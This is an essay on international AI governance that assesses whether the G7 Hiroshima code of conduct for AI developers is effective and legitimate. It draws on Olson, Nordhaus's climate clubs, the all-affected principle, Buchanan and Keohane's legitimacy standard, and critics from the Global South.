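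How much it matters that some developers stay outside a code depends on the danger. If a code leads OpenAI to fix a fault that makes its model give bad medical advice, OpenAI's users are safer whatever DeepSeek does. But a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, so one capable model outside the code can undo much of its benefit against such misuse.

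Hosting developers also gives a government a reason to regulate them lightly. In a March 2026 message to the Friends Group, Japan's prime minister said she had made AI a cornerstone of national growth strategy (Takaichi, 2026, *The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*). Governments that want growth from AI may still write good safety rules, since accidents are bad for business, but they have a stake in the companies' success that most other countries lack.

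### Why small groups agree sooner

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the American economist Mancur Olson, gives the classic explanation of why small groups get things done. It concerns collective goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they helped to pay. Suppose a lighthouse costs 100 and would save the shipping firms in a harbour 300 in total. If there are thirty equal firms, each gains only 10, so none will build the lighthouse alone and each hopes that the others will. If one firm owns half the ships, it gains 150 and will build the lighthouse even if nobody else contributes. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged".

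A member who fails to contribute is also much easier to notice in a group of five than in a group of two hundred, and bargaining takes more time and effort as the number of parties grows.

The history of the Hiroshima code fits Olson's theory quite well. The United States, home to most of the developers concerned, obtained voluntary commitments from its companies in July 2023, before the G7 had written anything. The developer Inflection AI, in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, praised the code for building on those commitments and ensuring that they applied "not just in the US but globally". The United States, the G7's largest member, had supplied much of the content, which the other six could adopt and extend.

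But writing a text is easier than the rest of an AI safety regime, which involves months of testing, security staff and delayed releases. The G7 left these to the companies. Its code required almost nothing of the seven governments and the EU, so the speed with which they finished it is weak evidence that they could quickly agree on something more demanding. Large forums can also produce undemanding texts at a reasonable speed. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI by consensus in March 2024, less than five months after the G7 code, although that resolution contains far less detail for developers.

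Speed may also explain why the code has no thresholds. Matsuo says the drafters had to put international consensus first while being as specific as they could, and he considers the detail they achieved a success. Nobody could measure the most serious risks well in 2023, so a threshold written that autumn might have been a bad one.

The haste of 2023 can explain why the first version of the G7 code lacked thresholds, but not why the code still lacks them. The Seoul commitments introduced thresholds only seven months after the code, with a Chinese developer among the first signatories, and the G7 could have added a similar requirement at any time since. In its Paris ministerial declaration (G7 2026), the G7 praised the revised reporting framework as a way to make risk assessments more consistent, but did not call for thresholds.

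### Shared values and exact wording

Seven governments that broadly agree on what they want to protect should need fewer vague compromises. In April 2023, three weeks before the Hiroshima summit, the G7's digital ministers agreed, according to the Washington Post, on five principles for new technologies: the rule of law, human rights, due process, democracy and making use of opportunities for innovation.

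The code's preamble and list of risks both refer to democratic values. A forum that included China would probably have struggled to agree on this wording, or have understood it very differently.

Despite the G7's shared values, the drafters kept some of the wording abstract so that people with various perspectives could agree on it, according to an article by the Government of Japan. Vague UN texts are usually explained the same way, but the G7 is a group of wealthy allies. In December 2023 the G7's leaders acknowledged that the specifics of their vision of trustworthy AI might vary among members, according to Digital Policy Alert.

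Habuka and Socol de la Osa support the process but find that the code's "lack of specificity currently limits its practical utility". They want the G7 to add a common glossary, clearer risk categories, standard formats for reporting incidents, and ways for people harmed by AI to obtain redress. They also want rules for governments' own use of AI. In their 2024 survey of national laws, they found comprehensive legislation in the EU, a similar bill in Canada, and lighter or sector-by-sector approaches in Japan, Britain and the United States.

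The members' policies have since diverged further. Canada's bill did not become law, the EU can now fine developers, and the United States declined to join the other six members in a statement on frontier AI. The Paris declaration that all seven accepted in May commits them to "innovation-friendly" approaches, a phrase that governments can use whether they have strict laws or almost none.

Defenders reply that members can share values without having identical laws. They see the code as a common reference, meant to let a company use much of the same paperwork in Brussels, Tokyo and Washington. The World Economic Forum (2025) defends the process as a flexible framework that can connect different national systems. Habuka and Socol de la Osa found that the code overlapped considerably with what each G7 member was already doing.

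That is a reasonable defence of the code, but anyone who makes it must give up the claim that a like-minded group writes more exact rules. It also makes the overlap less impressive, because a request that companies manage risks "as appropriate" is compatible with almost any national law on AI, including laws that have little in common.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Olson's theory explains why a small group might produce rules, but not why anyone outside the group would follow them. The economist William Nordhaus addressed that problem for climate change in *Climate Clubs* (2015). He defines a club differently from the political scientists, as a voluntary group whose members benefit from sharing the cost of producing something with the character of a public good.

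Nordhaus first models countries that each act only in their own interest. In his simplest model, damage is proportional to the size of a country's economy, so if a ton of carbon dioxide causes $25 of damage worldwide, a country with a tenth of world output suffers $2.50 of it. That country will pay up to $2.50 to avoid emitting the ton and ignore the other $22.50, which falls on foreigners. The average carbon price across the world then equals $25 multiplied by the sum of the squares of all countries' shares of output. This sum would be 0.1 for ten equal countries, and Nordhaus puts it at about 0.12 for the real world, which gives an average price of around $3 when the efficient price is $25.

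Two countries that agree to consider the damage their emissions do to each other will both raise their carbon price, and both gain. Each additional member pushes the price higher, which makes it more tempting to leave and benefit from the others' efforts without contributing. In Nordhaus's simple model with identical countries, only groups of two or three are stable. Ten countries would form five pairs, and the carbon price would reach a fifth of the efficient level. Without penalties, agreements tend to have few members or require little of them, which Nordhaus calls the small coalition paradox.

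Nordhaus's solution is to penalise countries that stay out. Members of the club adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff, perhaps 2 per cent, on everything they import from non-members. He estimates that the United States would lose $10 billion a year if it stayed outside a club that every other region had joined, so it would do better to join if the net cost of joining, including the cost of cutting emissions, were less than that. In his model, a low tariff can attract most countries as long as the carbon price is no higher than about $50 a ton.

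If members punished a polluting country by polluting more themselves, they would suffer too, so the threat would not be credible. A tariff comes from outside the climate agreement and, in Nordhaus's model, benefits the countries that impose it. He accepts that it would conflict with existing trade law, which governments would have to amend, and he would exempt the poorest countries.

Nordhaus names four conditions for a successful club: there is a shared good, each member gains from the arrangement, members can exclude or penalise outsiders at little loss to themselves, and no member wants to leave. The Hiroshima code arguably meets the first two, since safer AI is a shared good and governments that endorse the code give up very little for it. It fails the third because anyone can use the code free of charge, and if it makes a model safer, people in non-member countries benefit as much as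 anyone else. A developer that ignores the code pays no tariff and loses no customers in the G7. Meta and xAI have not reported under it, and they operate from the United States, the G7's largest member, without any penalty.

Some benefits are reserved for participants, but a logo on the OECD's page or a seat at Friends Group meetings is worth far less than exemption from a tariff on all of a country's exports. The code does meet the fourth condition, mainly because it asks so little of members that none has a reason to leave. Nordhaus's work therefore supports the code less than its defenders might hope. His theory predicts that a group without penalties can grow large only if it asks little of its members, and the Friends Group, which has no penalties and asks little, has grown to 69 countries.

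The G7 could turn the code into something closer to a climate club. Its governments buy a great deal of software and could, for example, choose to buy AI only from developers that report. The Paris declaration discusses guidelines for buying AI, but as a way to speed up government use of AI and make purchasing fair and transparent. A purchasing rule would give companies a commercial reason to take part. It would also shut out DeepSeek and Alibaba because of where they are based, however safe their models were, unless the OECD first let Chinese companies report. To get the benefits Nordhaus describes, the G7 would have to give up its current defence that the code forces nothing on anyone.

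### Justifying a rule by its results

Because the code carries no penalty, the case for it has to rest on what it achieves. Suppose a new model is good at finding flaws in hospital software, and because of the code, its American developer tests for this ability and releases the model only after blocking requests to use it. A clinic in Nairobi that uses the software is then safer, although Kenya had no part in writing the code. If a patient there asked what gave seven foreign governments the right to make this rule, a defender could argue from output legitimacy that it protected her records and placed no burden on her.

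The argument holds only if the developer ran the test or blocked the requests because of the code, and would not have done so anyway. No study has yet shown that a code has had this effect. Defenders can fairly respond that a voluntary code burdens outsiders very little, so even a modest chance of benefit makes it worth having. That response would not justify a code that restricted what outsiders could buy or build.

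The rule-makers must also know what outsiders' interests are, which is easy for some dangers. They can know without consulting Kenyans, for example, that Kenyans don't want terrorists to get help with a nerve agent. The output argument is strongest for risks of this kind.

Other rules involve trade-offs on which people reasonably differ. Suppose the G7 asked developers to stop publishing the weights of their most capable models. This would make misuse harder everywhere, but it would also hurt a start-up in Lagos that builds on free models because it cannot afford to pay an American company for access. Whether the extra safety justifies the lost access depends on how much people in Nigeria value each, and a group that never asked them would be guessing. The World Economic Forum, in the same article that praises the Hiroshima process, warns that governance models shaped outside the Global South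 could reinforce existing digital divides.

Nordhaus's model gives another reason for caution. In it, a coalition that considers only its own welfare reduces emissions by the efficient amount multiplied by its share of world output. Habuka and Socol de la Osa put the G7's share at 26.4 per cent in 2023, though it is over 40 per cent at market exchange rates. If AI worked the same way, a self-interested G7 would provide between a quarter and a half of the protection that is best for the world. The comparison is rough, because harm from AI may not be proportional to output and governments sometimes care about foreigners. But it shows how a group can make everyone safer and still do much less than outsiders would want.

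A more basic doubt, raised on the international law blog Opinio Juris, is that minilateralism is a theory about effectiveness and cannot establish whether an arrangement is right or just. On this view, a state's influence over a problem does not show that the state has authority to settle it. Someone who believes that good results confer authority will reject this distinction, but will then need evidence that the arrangement produces good results.

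### Joining later

Naím expected excluded countries to call his approach undemocratic. He answered that a small agreement can break a deadlock and become the foundation for a more inclusive agreement, provided it is open to any country "willing to play by the rules agreed upon by the original group". The G7 followed this plan closely. It finished its texts first, and the Friends Group then began with 49 countries and regions, including India, Argentina, Thailand, Laos and the United Arab Emirates.

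KrASIA's *Japan PM vows to lead international AI rules with new framework* (2024) reported that Kishida spoke of a framework of like-minded nations. But its members include Laos, a one-party state, and the Emirates, a federation of monarchies. Their membership makes the group more representative of the world but weakens the claim that shared democratic values hold it together. The G7 can still make that claim about the states that wrote the code, as long as it treats them differently from the later members.

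Later members endorse the code and help to apply it, but have no vote on changing it. The Friends Group's action plan for 2026 includes workshops on the reporting framework, which Thailand's foreign ministry is helping to run, and seminars involving Egypt's communications ministry. *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also lists a study of how the framework fits with national rules. The ministry is working on the study with Singapore's media regulator and a preparatory school. These projects could help governments that are short of experts, but they involve using the code and comparing it with other rules, not rewriting it.

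Defenders have two good replies. First, a government that joins can argue its case within the group. In *Australia joins Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group* (2024), Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources expected the group to help "diverse Indo-Pacific voices" contribute. Second, the texts can change. The G7's ministers promised in 2023 to review them as necessary, including through "ongoing inclusive" consultations, so that they stay fit for purpose. The OECD has already revised its questionnaire.

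However, the code still consists of the eleven actions of October 2023, and the G7 has no procedure for India or Thailand to put an amendment to a vote. The G7 could let the Friends propose changes and commit to publishing its reasons for rejecting any. The Friends could then do more than agree to the code, and the G7 would give up little because it would still make the final decision. Until then, later admission mainly shows that many governments find the code acceptable, and accepting it is easier because it requires so little of them.

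A small agreement can also make a larger one harder to reach. Opinio Juris gives the example of regional trade groups, which may become rival blocs instead of leading to a global deal. The G7 and China each issued AI governance texts in October 2023, and three years later no code for developers has the backing of both. Defenders can point out that the two sides might have been just as far apart without the Hiroshima process, and that companies such as Zhipu have signed both the Seoul and the Chinese commitments. Opinio Juris mostly agrees with Naím, and accepts that small regimes sometimes lead to larger ones that work.

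## The case that small groups lack the right to set these rules

When a small agreement grows into a larger one, the countries that join late still had no part in writing it. Some critics of the G7 think this matters however well its code works. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People should have a say in decisions that affect them.
2. Advanced AI affects nearly everyone.
3. The G7 and similar clubs give most people no say in their codes.
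4. Those codes therefore lack legitimacy.

Governments representing about an eighth of the world's people wrote the Hiroshima code, so few people dispute that most of humanity had no say in it. It is harder to show that people are entitled to a say in whatever affects them, that the code, and not only AI in general, affects them, and that rules made without them are illegitimate.

### Affected or subjected

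Philosophers call the idea in step 1 the all-affected principle. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to Roman law under Justinian and illustrate it with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. The climate becomes milder in some countries, while others get worse storms, and nobody outside the United States has any democratic way to object. Under the principle, people in all these countries should be able to influence the decision.

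The narrower all-subjected principle gives a say only to people whom a rule binds. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin imagines a sealed-off country, rather like Japan before Commodore Perry arrived in 1853. Its laws bind and affect only its inhabitants, so both principles give the same people a vote. When countries trade, the principles can give different people a vote, because a government that dumps surplus grain abroad can ruin foreign farmers without binding them to anything. But even the all-subjected principle sometimes gives foreigners a say, because many states make it a crime for anyone, anywhere, to counterfeit their currency.

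A voluntary code can pass the all-subjected test but fail the all-affected test. The Hiroshima code binds nobody, so nobody has to obey a rule they had no part in making. But if it changes which dangers developers test for, it affects people in both San Francisco and Nairobi, and only those in San Francisco had a government that took part in the negotiations. A G7 treaty that bound Chinese developers would fail both tests.

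The choice between the principles depends on why people should have a say. Fung and Gray connect the all-subjected principle with a tradition going back to Locke and Rousseau, in which citizens have political rights because the state can coerce them. On that view, a code without penalties needs very little justification. Someone who thinks people deserve a say because their interests are at stake will instead ask how the code affects those interests.

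The argument is weak where it moves from step 2, which is about AI, to a conclusion about a code. No study has shown that the code changed what developers do, and if it changes nothing, it affects nobody. But the G7's defenders can't make this objection without giving up their own claim that the code makes people everywhere safer.

According to Fung and Gray, Goodin argued more broadly in 2007 that everyone a decision could possibly affect should have a vote on it. The G7 could have written a code that told companies when to stop development. On Goodin's view, the people such a code would have protected have a claim to a vote, even if the code the G7 chose does nothing for them.

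*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's broad reading as the only coherent one but argues that, read this way, the principle can't serve its purpose of drawing the boundaries of a democracy. Almost any important decision might affect almost anyone, so the whole world would vote on nearly everything.

This is a good objection to a worldwide vote on the Hiroshima code, but hardly anyone has proposed one. Having a say can also mean a right to speak, or a duty on decision-makers to consider how their choice affects outsiders. Fung and Gray suggest that the principle could serve as a tripwire, prompting someone to look into why a decision harmed people who had no influence over it. For example, the G7 could give Nigeria's regulator some say without a vote by letting it comment on a draft and giving it a reasoned answer.

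The all-affected principle also applies to companies. A shopkeeper in Lagos is probably affected more by OpenAI's decision to release a model than by anything in the G7's code, and she had no say in either. Critics who rely on the principle should therefore object to the developers' power at least as strongly as to the G7's. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence does so, and says the concentration of decision-making in the AI industry "cannot be justified".

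### The club model

The objection to small clubs of states making international rules is older than AI. *Power and Governance in a Partially Globalized World* (Keohane 2002) reprints an essay that Keohane and Joseph Nye, another American political scientist, wrote about the World Trade Organization (WTO) and similar bodies. They describe a "club model" that began with the Bretton Woods conference of 1944. Ministers with the same portfolio, at first from a fairly small number of relatively rich countries, met to make rules in their area. Trade ministers ran the trade agreements, and finance ministers ran the International Monetary Fund. They negotiated in secret and told their parliaments and publics afterwards.

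This kept out officials responsible for the environment or labour rights, who had no regular place in trade talks, and the public, who heard about a deal only once it was complete. Secrecy made bargaining easier, because ministers could put together packages that opponents at home found hard to take apart. Keohane and Nye consider the model a great success for international cooperation, but they think it created a democratic deficit. The abstract of their working paper, *Between Centralization and Fragmentation* (2001), emphasises the lack of politicians who connect these organisations to voters.

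The Hiroshima process fits the model fairly well. Digital ministers from rich countries agreed on a text, and their leaders told them to consult developing countries after it was finished. The process was more open than the old trade talks, though, because the EU and the United States took some comments on the draft principles, and the OECD publishes companies' reports.

The deficit that Keohane and Nye describe is mainly a problem for citizens of the member countries. A Canadian who dislikes the code can vote against the government that agreed to it, although the code is very unlikely to decide an election. A Nigerian does not have even that remote connection to the people who wrote it. Making ministers answer more directly to their own parliaments would help only the Canadian.

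After the WTO's 1999 meeting in Seattle, India's commerce minister, Murasoli Maran, complained that only about thirty countries had taken part in the consultations and more than a hundred had been shut out. But developing countries' governments did not necessarily want a more democratic club. Keohane and Nye observe that these governments wanted to join the club and have more power in it. The same governments led the opposition to admitting environment ministers and non-governmental organisations.

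### A standard between consent and world democracy

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) reject three simple accounts of what would give an international body the right to make rules.

One possible basis for the legitimacy of international rules is the consent of states. But many governments abuse their own people and have no right to rule at home, so they have no legitimacy to pass on. Requiring every state's consent would also give tyrannies a veto. A second basis is the consent of democracies alone, which is better but still not enough. A weak democracy may join a body because staying out would be ruinous, which is hardly free consent, and democratic governments tend to neglect foreigners. A third is worldwide democracy, but the institutions and shared public debate it needs don't exist.

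Buchanan and Keohane propose a more complex standard. Democracies that respect rights should give the institution their ongoing consent. The institution should be minimally acceptable morally, provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and have integrity, meaning that its conduct roughly matches its stated aims and procedures. Outsiders should also be able to find out what it does and challenge its aims. An institution does not have to pass every test completely, but its claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of the criteria of moral acceptability, benefit and integrity it meets, and the better it meets them.

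They say that legitimacy does not currently require everyone affected by an institution to take part in evaluating it. If they are right, step 4 does not follow from the first three. A club could give most people no say and still have the right to make rules, provided it did well on the other tests.

The standard is meant for institutions such as the WTO, which attach serious consequences to compliance. A company that ignores the Hiroshima code faces little penalty, and the G7 needs less authority to offer advice than to give orders. But the G7 presents the code as an international framework and wants other governments to support it, so it is fair to judge the G7 by a standard for international rule-makers.

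### Applying the standard to Hiroshima

The code does well on democratic consent. All seven states that wrote it are democracies, and Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe the wider package as the first on AI that the G7's democratic leaders agreed on. Another 62 countries have since endorsed the process. None of the seven has withdrawn, although the United States refused to join a G7 statement on frontier AI in October 2026. But Buchanan and Keohane warn that democracies tend to be richer than other states, so a body that answers only to them may end up serving the rich. The consent of seven wealthy governments is therefore weak evidence that the code suits poorer countries such as Malawi.

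Minimal moral acceptability is a low bar. An institution fails if it persistently violates the least controversial human rights, such as subsistence, physical security and freedom from slavery. The Hiroshima code violates none of these rights and tells companies to respect human rights, so it passes.

The code's comparative benefit is much less certain. It depends on whether the code achieves something that a feasible alternative would not, and whether switching to that alternative would be too burdensome. In October 2023 there was no detailed UN code for developers, so the realistic alternative to the G7's code was no international code at all. Compared with that, even a small improvement in testing would count as a benefit. But researchers have not shown an improvement, and European and Californian laws now require some of what is voluntary under the code.

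An institution can also weaken its claim to set these rules by remaining less effective than it could easily be, because this suggests that its leaders are incompetent or not really committed. The strongest criticism of this kind is probably that the G7 has still not added any thresholds to its code, more than two years after companies accepted them in Seoul, although the governments could easily have done so.

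Buchanan and Keohane test an institution's integrity by looking for an egregious gap between what it promises and what it does. Their example is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme in Iraq, in which more than half of the companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks. Nothing comparable has happened in the Hiroshima process. The G7 promised to monitor the code, and companies now publish reports, though the OECD doesn't verify them. The G7 also promised to review the code as necessary, but that promise is loose enough that leaving the eleven actions unchanged doesn't break it.

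Buchanan and Keohane also presume an institution illegitimate if its own procedures predictably undermine its main goals. The code's stated goal is safe AI "worldwide", yet the OECD's eligibility rules stop DeepSeek and Alibaba from reporting. The OECD could let them report without giving China a vote on the code, so it is choosing to leave out some of the developers whose models people download most widely.

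### Who can hold the G7 to account?

Buchanan and Keohane say accountability needs a standard, information about whether someone has met it, and a way to penalise failure. The Hiroshima process is weak on all three for companies, because its code is vague, companies supply the information themselves, and the worst penalty is losing the right to use a logo.

It also matters to whom the G7 governments are accountable. The World Bank has long been accountable mainly to its biggest donors, so more accountability of that kind would only have strengthened their control. Buchanan and Keohane therefore want outsiders to be able to question an institution's aims and whose interests it should serve. They say institutions should give public reasons for their main decisions and leave time for criticism, perhaps through a procedure like the one US agencies use for draft rules.

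The G7 consulted poorly in 2023, leaving almost no time to consider comments on its draft principles. The process has since become more open. Anyone can read the companies' reports and the questionnaire, and researchers have criticised both.

Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who won't let the buyer's mechanic look at the car, which leads a sensible buyer to assume the worst. They expect campaigners, academics and other outside groups to inspect institutions as the mechanic would inspect the car, partly because such groups can speak up for foreigners whom democratic governments neglect.

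Most of the outside groups that examine the Hiroshima process are based in G7 countries. The closest studies of the code and the reports come from Brookings in Washington, the University of Tokyo and CeSIA in France. Global Partners Digital is in London and CAIDP is in Washington. These groups have criticised the process freely, but they are less likely than a group in Dakar or Dhaka to notice that a model fails in Wolof or Bengali. The G7 could pay for groups outside its members to examine the reports, which would improve outside scrutiny without changing who votes on the code.

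Under the standard, the G7 has a right to issue the code as advice, and outsiders have no good reason to obstruct companies that follow it. But the G7 cannot claim that others ought to accept the code because the G7 wrote it. The code's benefits are too uncertain, and scrutiny of it is too concentrated in rich countries.

### Five critics with different aims

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence comes closest to making the argument in its general form. It says equity requires more people to have a meaningful role in governing a technology that affects them, and doubts that any group of states "could (or should)" control AI. It also argues, on practical grounds, that companies and risks will move to wherever rules are weakest unless the rules are global. The body wanted UN institutions to connect existing efforts, and it wanted a fund and a network to help poorer countries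 build their own capacity. It didn't ask the G7 to give up its code. Its experts approved the report by majority consensus, so not every member necessarily agreed with each point.

The Group of 77 (G77), a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that negotiates jointly at the UN, is more concerned with development. At a summit in Havana in September 2023, its members and China rejected technological monopolies that hold back developing countries. They wanted technology, finance and training, with the UN in a central role. A safer American model would not meet those demands if people in developing countries couldn't afford to use it.

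African governments share these aims but put more emphasis on building their own systems. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, and the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, from a summit in Kigali in April 2025, proposed a $60 billion fund. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes an African "AI factory" initiative to develop models in African languages and charge for them in local currencies. The Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argued in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that Western AI often suits African problems badly, crowds out local products and leaves the continent dependent. She objected mainly to companies, and a more representative code would not remove that objection.

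India's government wants access to technology and a seat in the forums where others now make decisions. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that governance also meant access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. But India has joined the Friends Group and hosted its own summit, so it works within small forums as well as criticising them. Some Indian scholars are more sceptical of international bodies in general. B. S. Chimni argued in *International Institutions Today* (2004) that they together form an emerging "imperial global state" that serves powerful countries and global capital. Several of the bodies he had in mind have nearly universal membership, so on his view giving every country a seat would not be enough.

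China presents itself as the defender of excluded countries, but it also has its own interests. Global Partners Digital notes that China announced its 2023 governance initiative a day after new US restrictions on advanced chips. In July 2025, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, rejects a "closed rule system" defined by a few countries. It presents the proposed organisation as a platform for the Global South, and Chinese open models as a way to make AI affordable. It also reports that the BRICS countries and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which both include China, have backed a central role for the UN.

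These critics agree that a few rich countries should not set the rules alone, but they would disagree about what to do next. A place in the G7's negotiations could satisfy India but would do nothing for most of the G77, and a Chinese-led organisation might leave African countries as dependent on foreign technology as before.

### What the codes leave out

Many of these critics also object to what the codes leave out. Yao lists the main obstacles for developing countries as a lack of computing power and expertise, high costs and weak support for local languages. He argues that without help, those countries may remain suppliers of data, customers and followers of other people's rules. Labour campaigners add that the codes also leave out the people who label data for AI companies. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya had labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI,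 through an outsourcing firm, for less than $2 an hour.

The complaint about development is only partly right, because the code has an action on what CAIDP summarises as "AI for global challenges". Under this action, developers should work with civil society and community groups to decide which challenges matter most. But it includes no help for poor countries to build AI themselves, so a company could satisfy it by designing a health app in California for clinics in Ghana.

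The Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments contain nothing about sharing computing power and no request that developers test models in more languages.

The text of the code published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs never mentions people who label data, even in the action on data quality. But under its preamble, companies should act in line with the UN's principles on business and human rights and the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Both cover workers' rights, including at a company's suppliers. A labeller in Nairobi could therefore argue that the code covers her treatment, but she would have to base her argument on those two documents.

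Buchanan and Keohane would not accept that these gaps alone make a code illegitimate. They use the term "duty dumping" for the assumption that an institution must do something merely because it can and nobody else is doing it. The G7 could pay for data centres in Africa, but it doesn't follow that a code on safe development is illegitimate without a plan for them. The responsibility might belong to development banks, companies or national governments, and somebody would have to argue for a fair way to divide it.

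The reply works less well for languages. A model whose safeguards fail in Hausa has the kind of safety problem the code is meant to address, so leaving languages out makes the code less effective. People outside the G7 would probably have pointed out this gap, which gives some practical support to the case for including them.

### Would a wider forum be fairer?

Defenders of the G7 can reply that seats for more governments would not give more people a say, because many governments do not speak for their citizens and the all-affected principle is about people. Buchanan and Keohane agree that an oppressive state can't confer legitimacy. This is a reason to hear from journalists, unions and researchers as well as ministers, but it doesn't entitle the G7 to speak for citizens whose own governments don't. Some G77 governments would object to hearing from these groups more than they object to the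 present arrangement. Outside groups also can't fully replace a government. Natorski finds that states still make the decisive choices about voluntary international texts, even in forums that admit companies and campaigners.

Giving each state one vote also represents people very unequally. China and India have about 35 per cent of the world's population but 1 per cent of the votes in the General Assembly. A critic who objects that the G7 represents too few people should find this troubling too.

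Giving every person an equal vote might still be unfair if a decision affects some people much more than others. *The All Affected Principle*, by Angell and Huseby, discusses weighting each person's vote by how much is at stake for them. A translator who may lose her job to AI could then have more say over AI rules than a farmer who rarely uses it. The paper also examines a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power to spread across decisions as they liked. The farmer might then save her votes for water policy. Neither scheme looks practical for a code of conduct, but neither would lead to a body like the G7 or the General Assembly.

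China's alternative may be another club. Chatham House names China's proposed organisation alongside Pax Silica, a US-led grouping, and doubts that the UN can compete with either. The organisation would avoid the objection if any state could join and all members could help write its rules. If China and a few partners settled the rules first and then invited others to accept them, they would repeat what the G7 did with the Friends Group. States could also remain dependent on foreign technology while calling their systems sovereign. Yao describes Malaysia's AI system as sovereign, although parts of it run on Chinese chips and models. This weakens China's claim to offer a fairer process, but it does not give the G7 a right that it otherwise lacks.

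The strongest reply is that being excluded from negotiating such a weak code does little harm. The code gives a Kenyan company no new duties, and a Kenyan minister who had attended the negotiations might have won one more loosely worded clause. This is a minor wrong compared with exclusion from setting trade rules, which can close a market.

The reply is sound for the code as it stands, and it shows that the argument for illegitimacy goes too far. But it holds only while the code remains weak. If companies began to use the code's list of risks to decide what to test, leaving out a clause on languages could expose Hausa speakers to dangers that English speakers no longer faced. Hausa speakers would then have a serious complaint about their exclusion, even if no government had made the code compulsory.

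## The case for dividing the work, and the case for national control

The G7's defenders and critics mostly argue about which forum should write rules for AI developers. Some researchers would divide the job among several forums. The US administration under President Trump would leave the rules to each country rather than to any international forum.

### A network of forums

By early 2025 the G7, the OECD, the UN, the Council of Europe and several regional bodies had all issued texts on AI. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested a central regulator similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) calls this premature and proposes keeping the existing forums and connecting them better. Its model is the internet, which has no central governing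 body and can route data around a failed cable. In a network of forums, another can likewise carry on if one stalls. Forums can also try different approaches at the same time and find out which work.

In this network, the G7 starts projects and other bodies spread them. Japan proposed a study of AI to the G7's digital ministers in 2016, and the OECD developed it into its AI Principles. The Hiroshima code later spread in much the same way, through the OECD and the Friends Group. Kerry and colleagues think it makes sense to start with the G7, for the reasons its defenders usually give. They also want the G7 to involve more governments, and poorer countries to have better access to the bodies that write technical standards. The main one for AI is SC 42, a joint committee of two international standards organisations. In early 2025 it had members from 59 countries and had published 21 standards.

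Meta, Google and Microsoft fund one or both of the institutes behind the study, Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies. These companies would probably prefer a loose network to a world regulator, but that does not make the argument wrong.

### What regional bodies could add

In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) studied four forums that they think Western debates overlook: Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), whose 21 members include the United States and China; the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN); the African Union; and the G20. They collected 327 documents on AI from 2015 to 2024, used a language model to sort passages by theme, and checked the quotations by hand. Ten themes, including education, jobs, climate and gender equality, came up at least eight times in each forum's documents.

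The researchers conclude that the forums largely agree on the problems but use different tools. To reduce bias, for example, APEC favours trials under a regulator's supervision, while ASEAN asks businesses that deploy AI to build in safeguards. The African Union wants to close the social gaps that AI might widen, and the G20 wants training data from more languages and cultures. Turobov and colleagues call these tools functionally equivalent, meaning they do the same job, so countries could cooperate without adopting identical laws. The region with the most experience of a subject would lead on it, so ASEAN might lead on cybersecurity and the African Union on farming.

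The study shows that the forums' texts have similar aims, but not that their tools work equally well. The researchers did not measure bias in any AI system, and a supervised trial might catch a fault that a pledge about training data would miss. The shared themes also have little to do with frontier models. AI risk as a separate theme reached the threshold of eight mentions in only two of the four forums, the African Union and the G20.

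### A possible division of tasks

Neither study fully specifies who would do what, but together they suggest roughly the division of work below. The example is a test of whether a model will help criminals break into computers if they ask in a language other than English.

| Body | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| G7, with the OECD's staff | Draft technical rules quickly | Write the test and add a question about it to the reporting framework |
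| SC 42 | Turn drafts into standards | Settle the method, so that two laboratories get comparable results |
| ASEAN, the African Union and other regional bodies | Adapt the rules | Supply prompts in Thai or Hausa, and advise local businesses that use the model |
| UN | Provide shared science and a place to object | Review the evidence and hear complaints about the test |
| National governments and the EU | Make and enforce law | Decide whether developers must run the test |

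Regional bodies would have substantial work to do, because a rule designed for firms with legal departments would miss most very small businesses. ASEAN estimates that these businesses employ about 117 million people in South-East Asia, more than formal companies do.

It is less clear who would settle conflicts. Suppose the G7 asked developers to store users' prompts in one place to detect cyberattacks, and Nigeria required companies to keep Nigerians' data in Nigeria. Nigeria's position has support in the African Union's data policy, under which a state should control data generated on its territory. Kerry and colleagues do not want an international "traffic cop". Turobov and colleagues propose a formal diplomatic procedure for assessing whether different rules achieve the same result, but it would not produce a ruling.

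National law would therefore decide most cases. Developers that follow the Hiroshima code already agree to obey the laws that apply to them, so Nigeria's law would prevail in Nigeria. If two countries' laws conflicted, a company would have to satisfy both or leave one market, and it would be more likely to leave a small one. The WTO can hear disputes about binding technical rules that restrict trade, but its appeals body has not had enough judges to hear cases since 2019. A divided system could work without a supreme authority as long as its international rules stayed voluntary. Binding rules would need a court or an arbitrator, and neither study proposes one.

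### Too many meetings

A network of forums is hard on states with few diplomats. The African Union complained in 2024 that most meetings take place in rich countries' cities, where travel is expensive. A ministry with two AI specialists would have to choose among the Friends Group, the standards committee, the UN's dialogue, its own regional body and the next AI summit.

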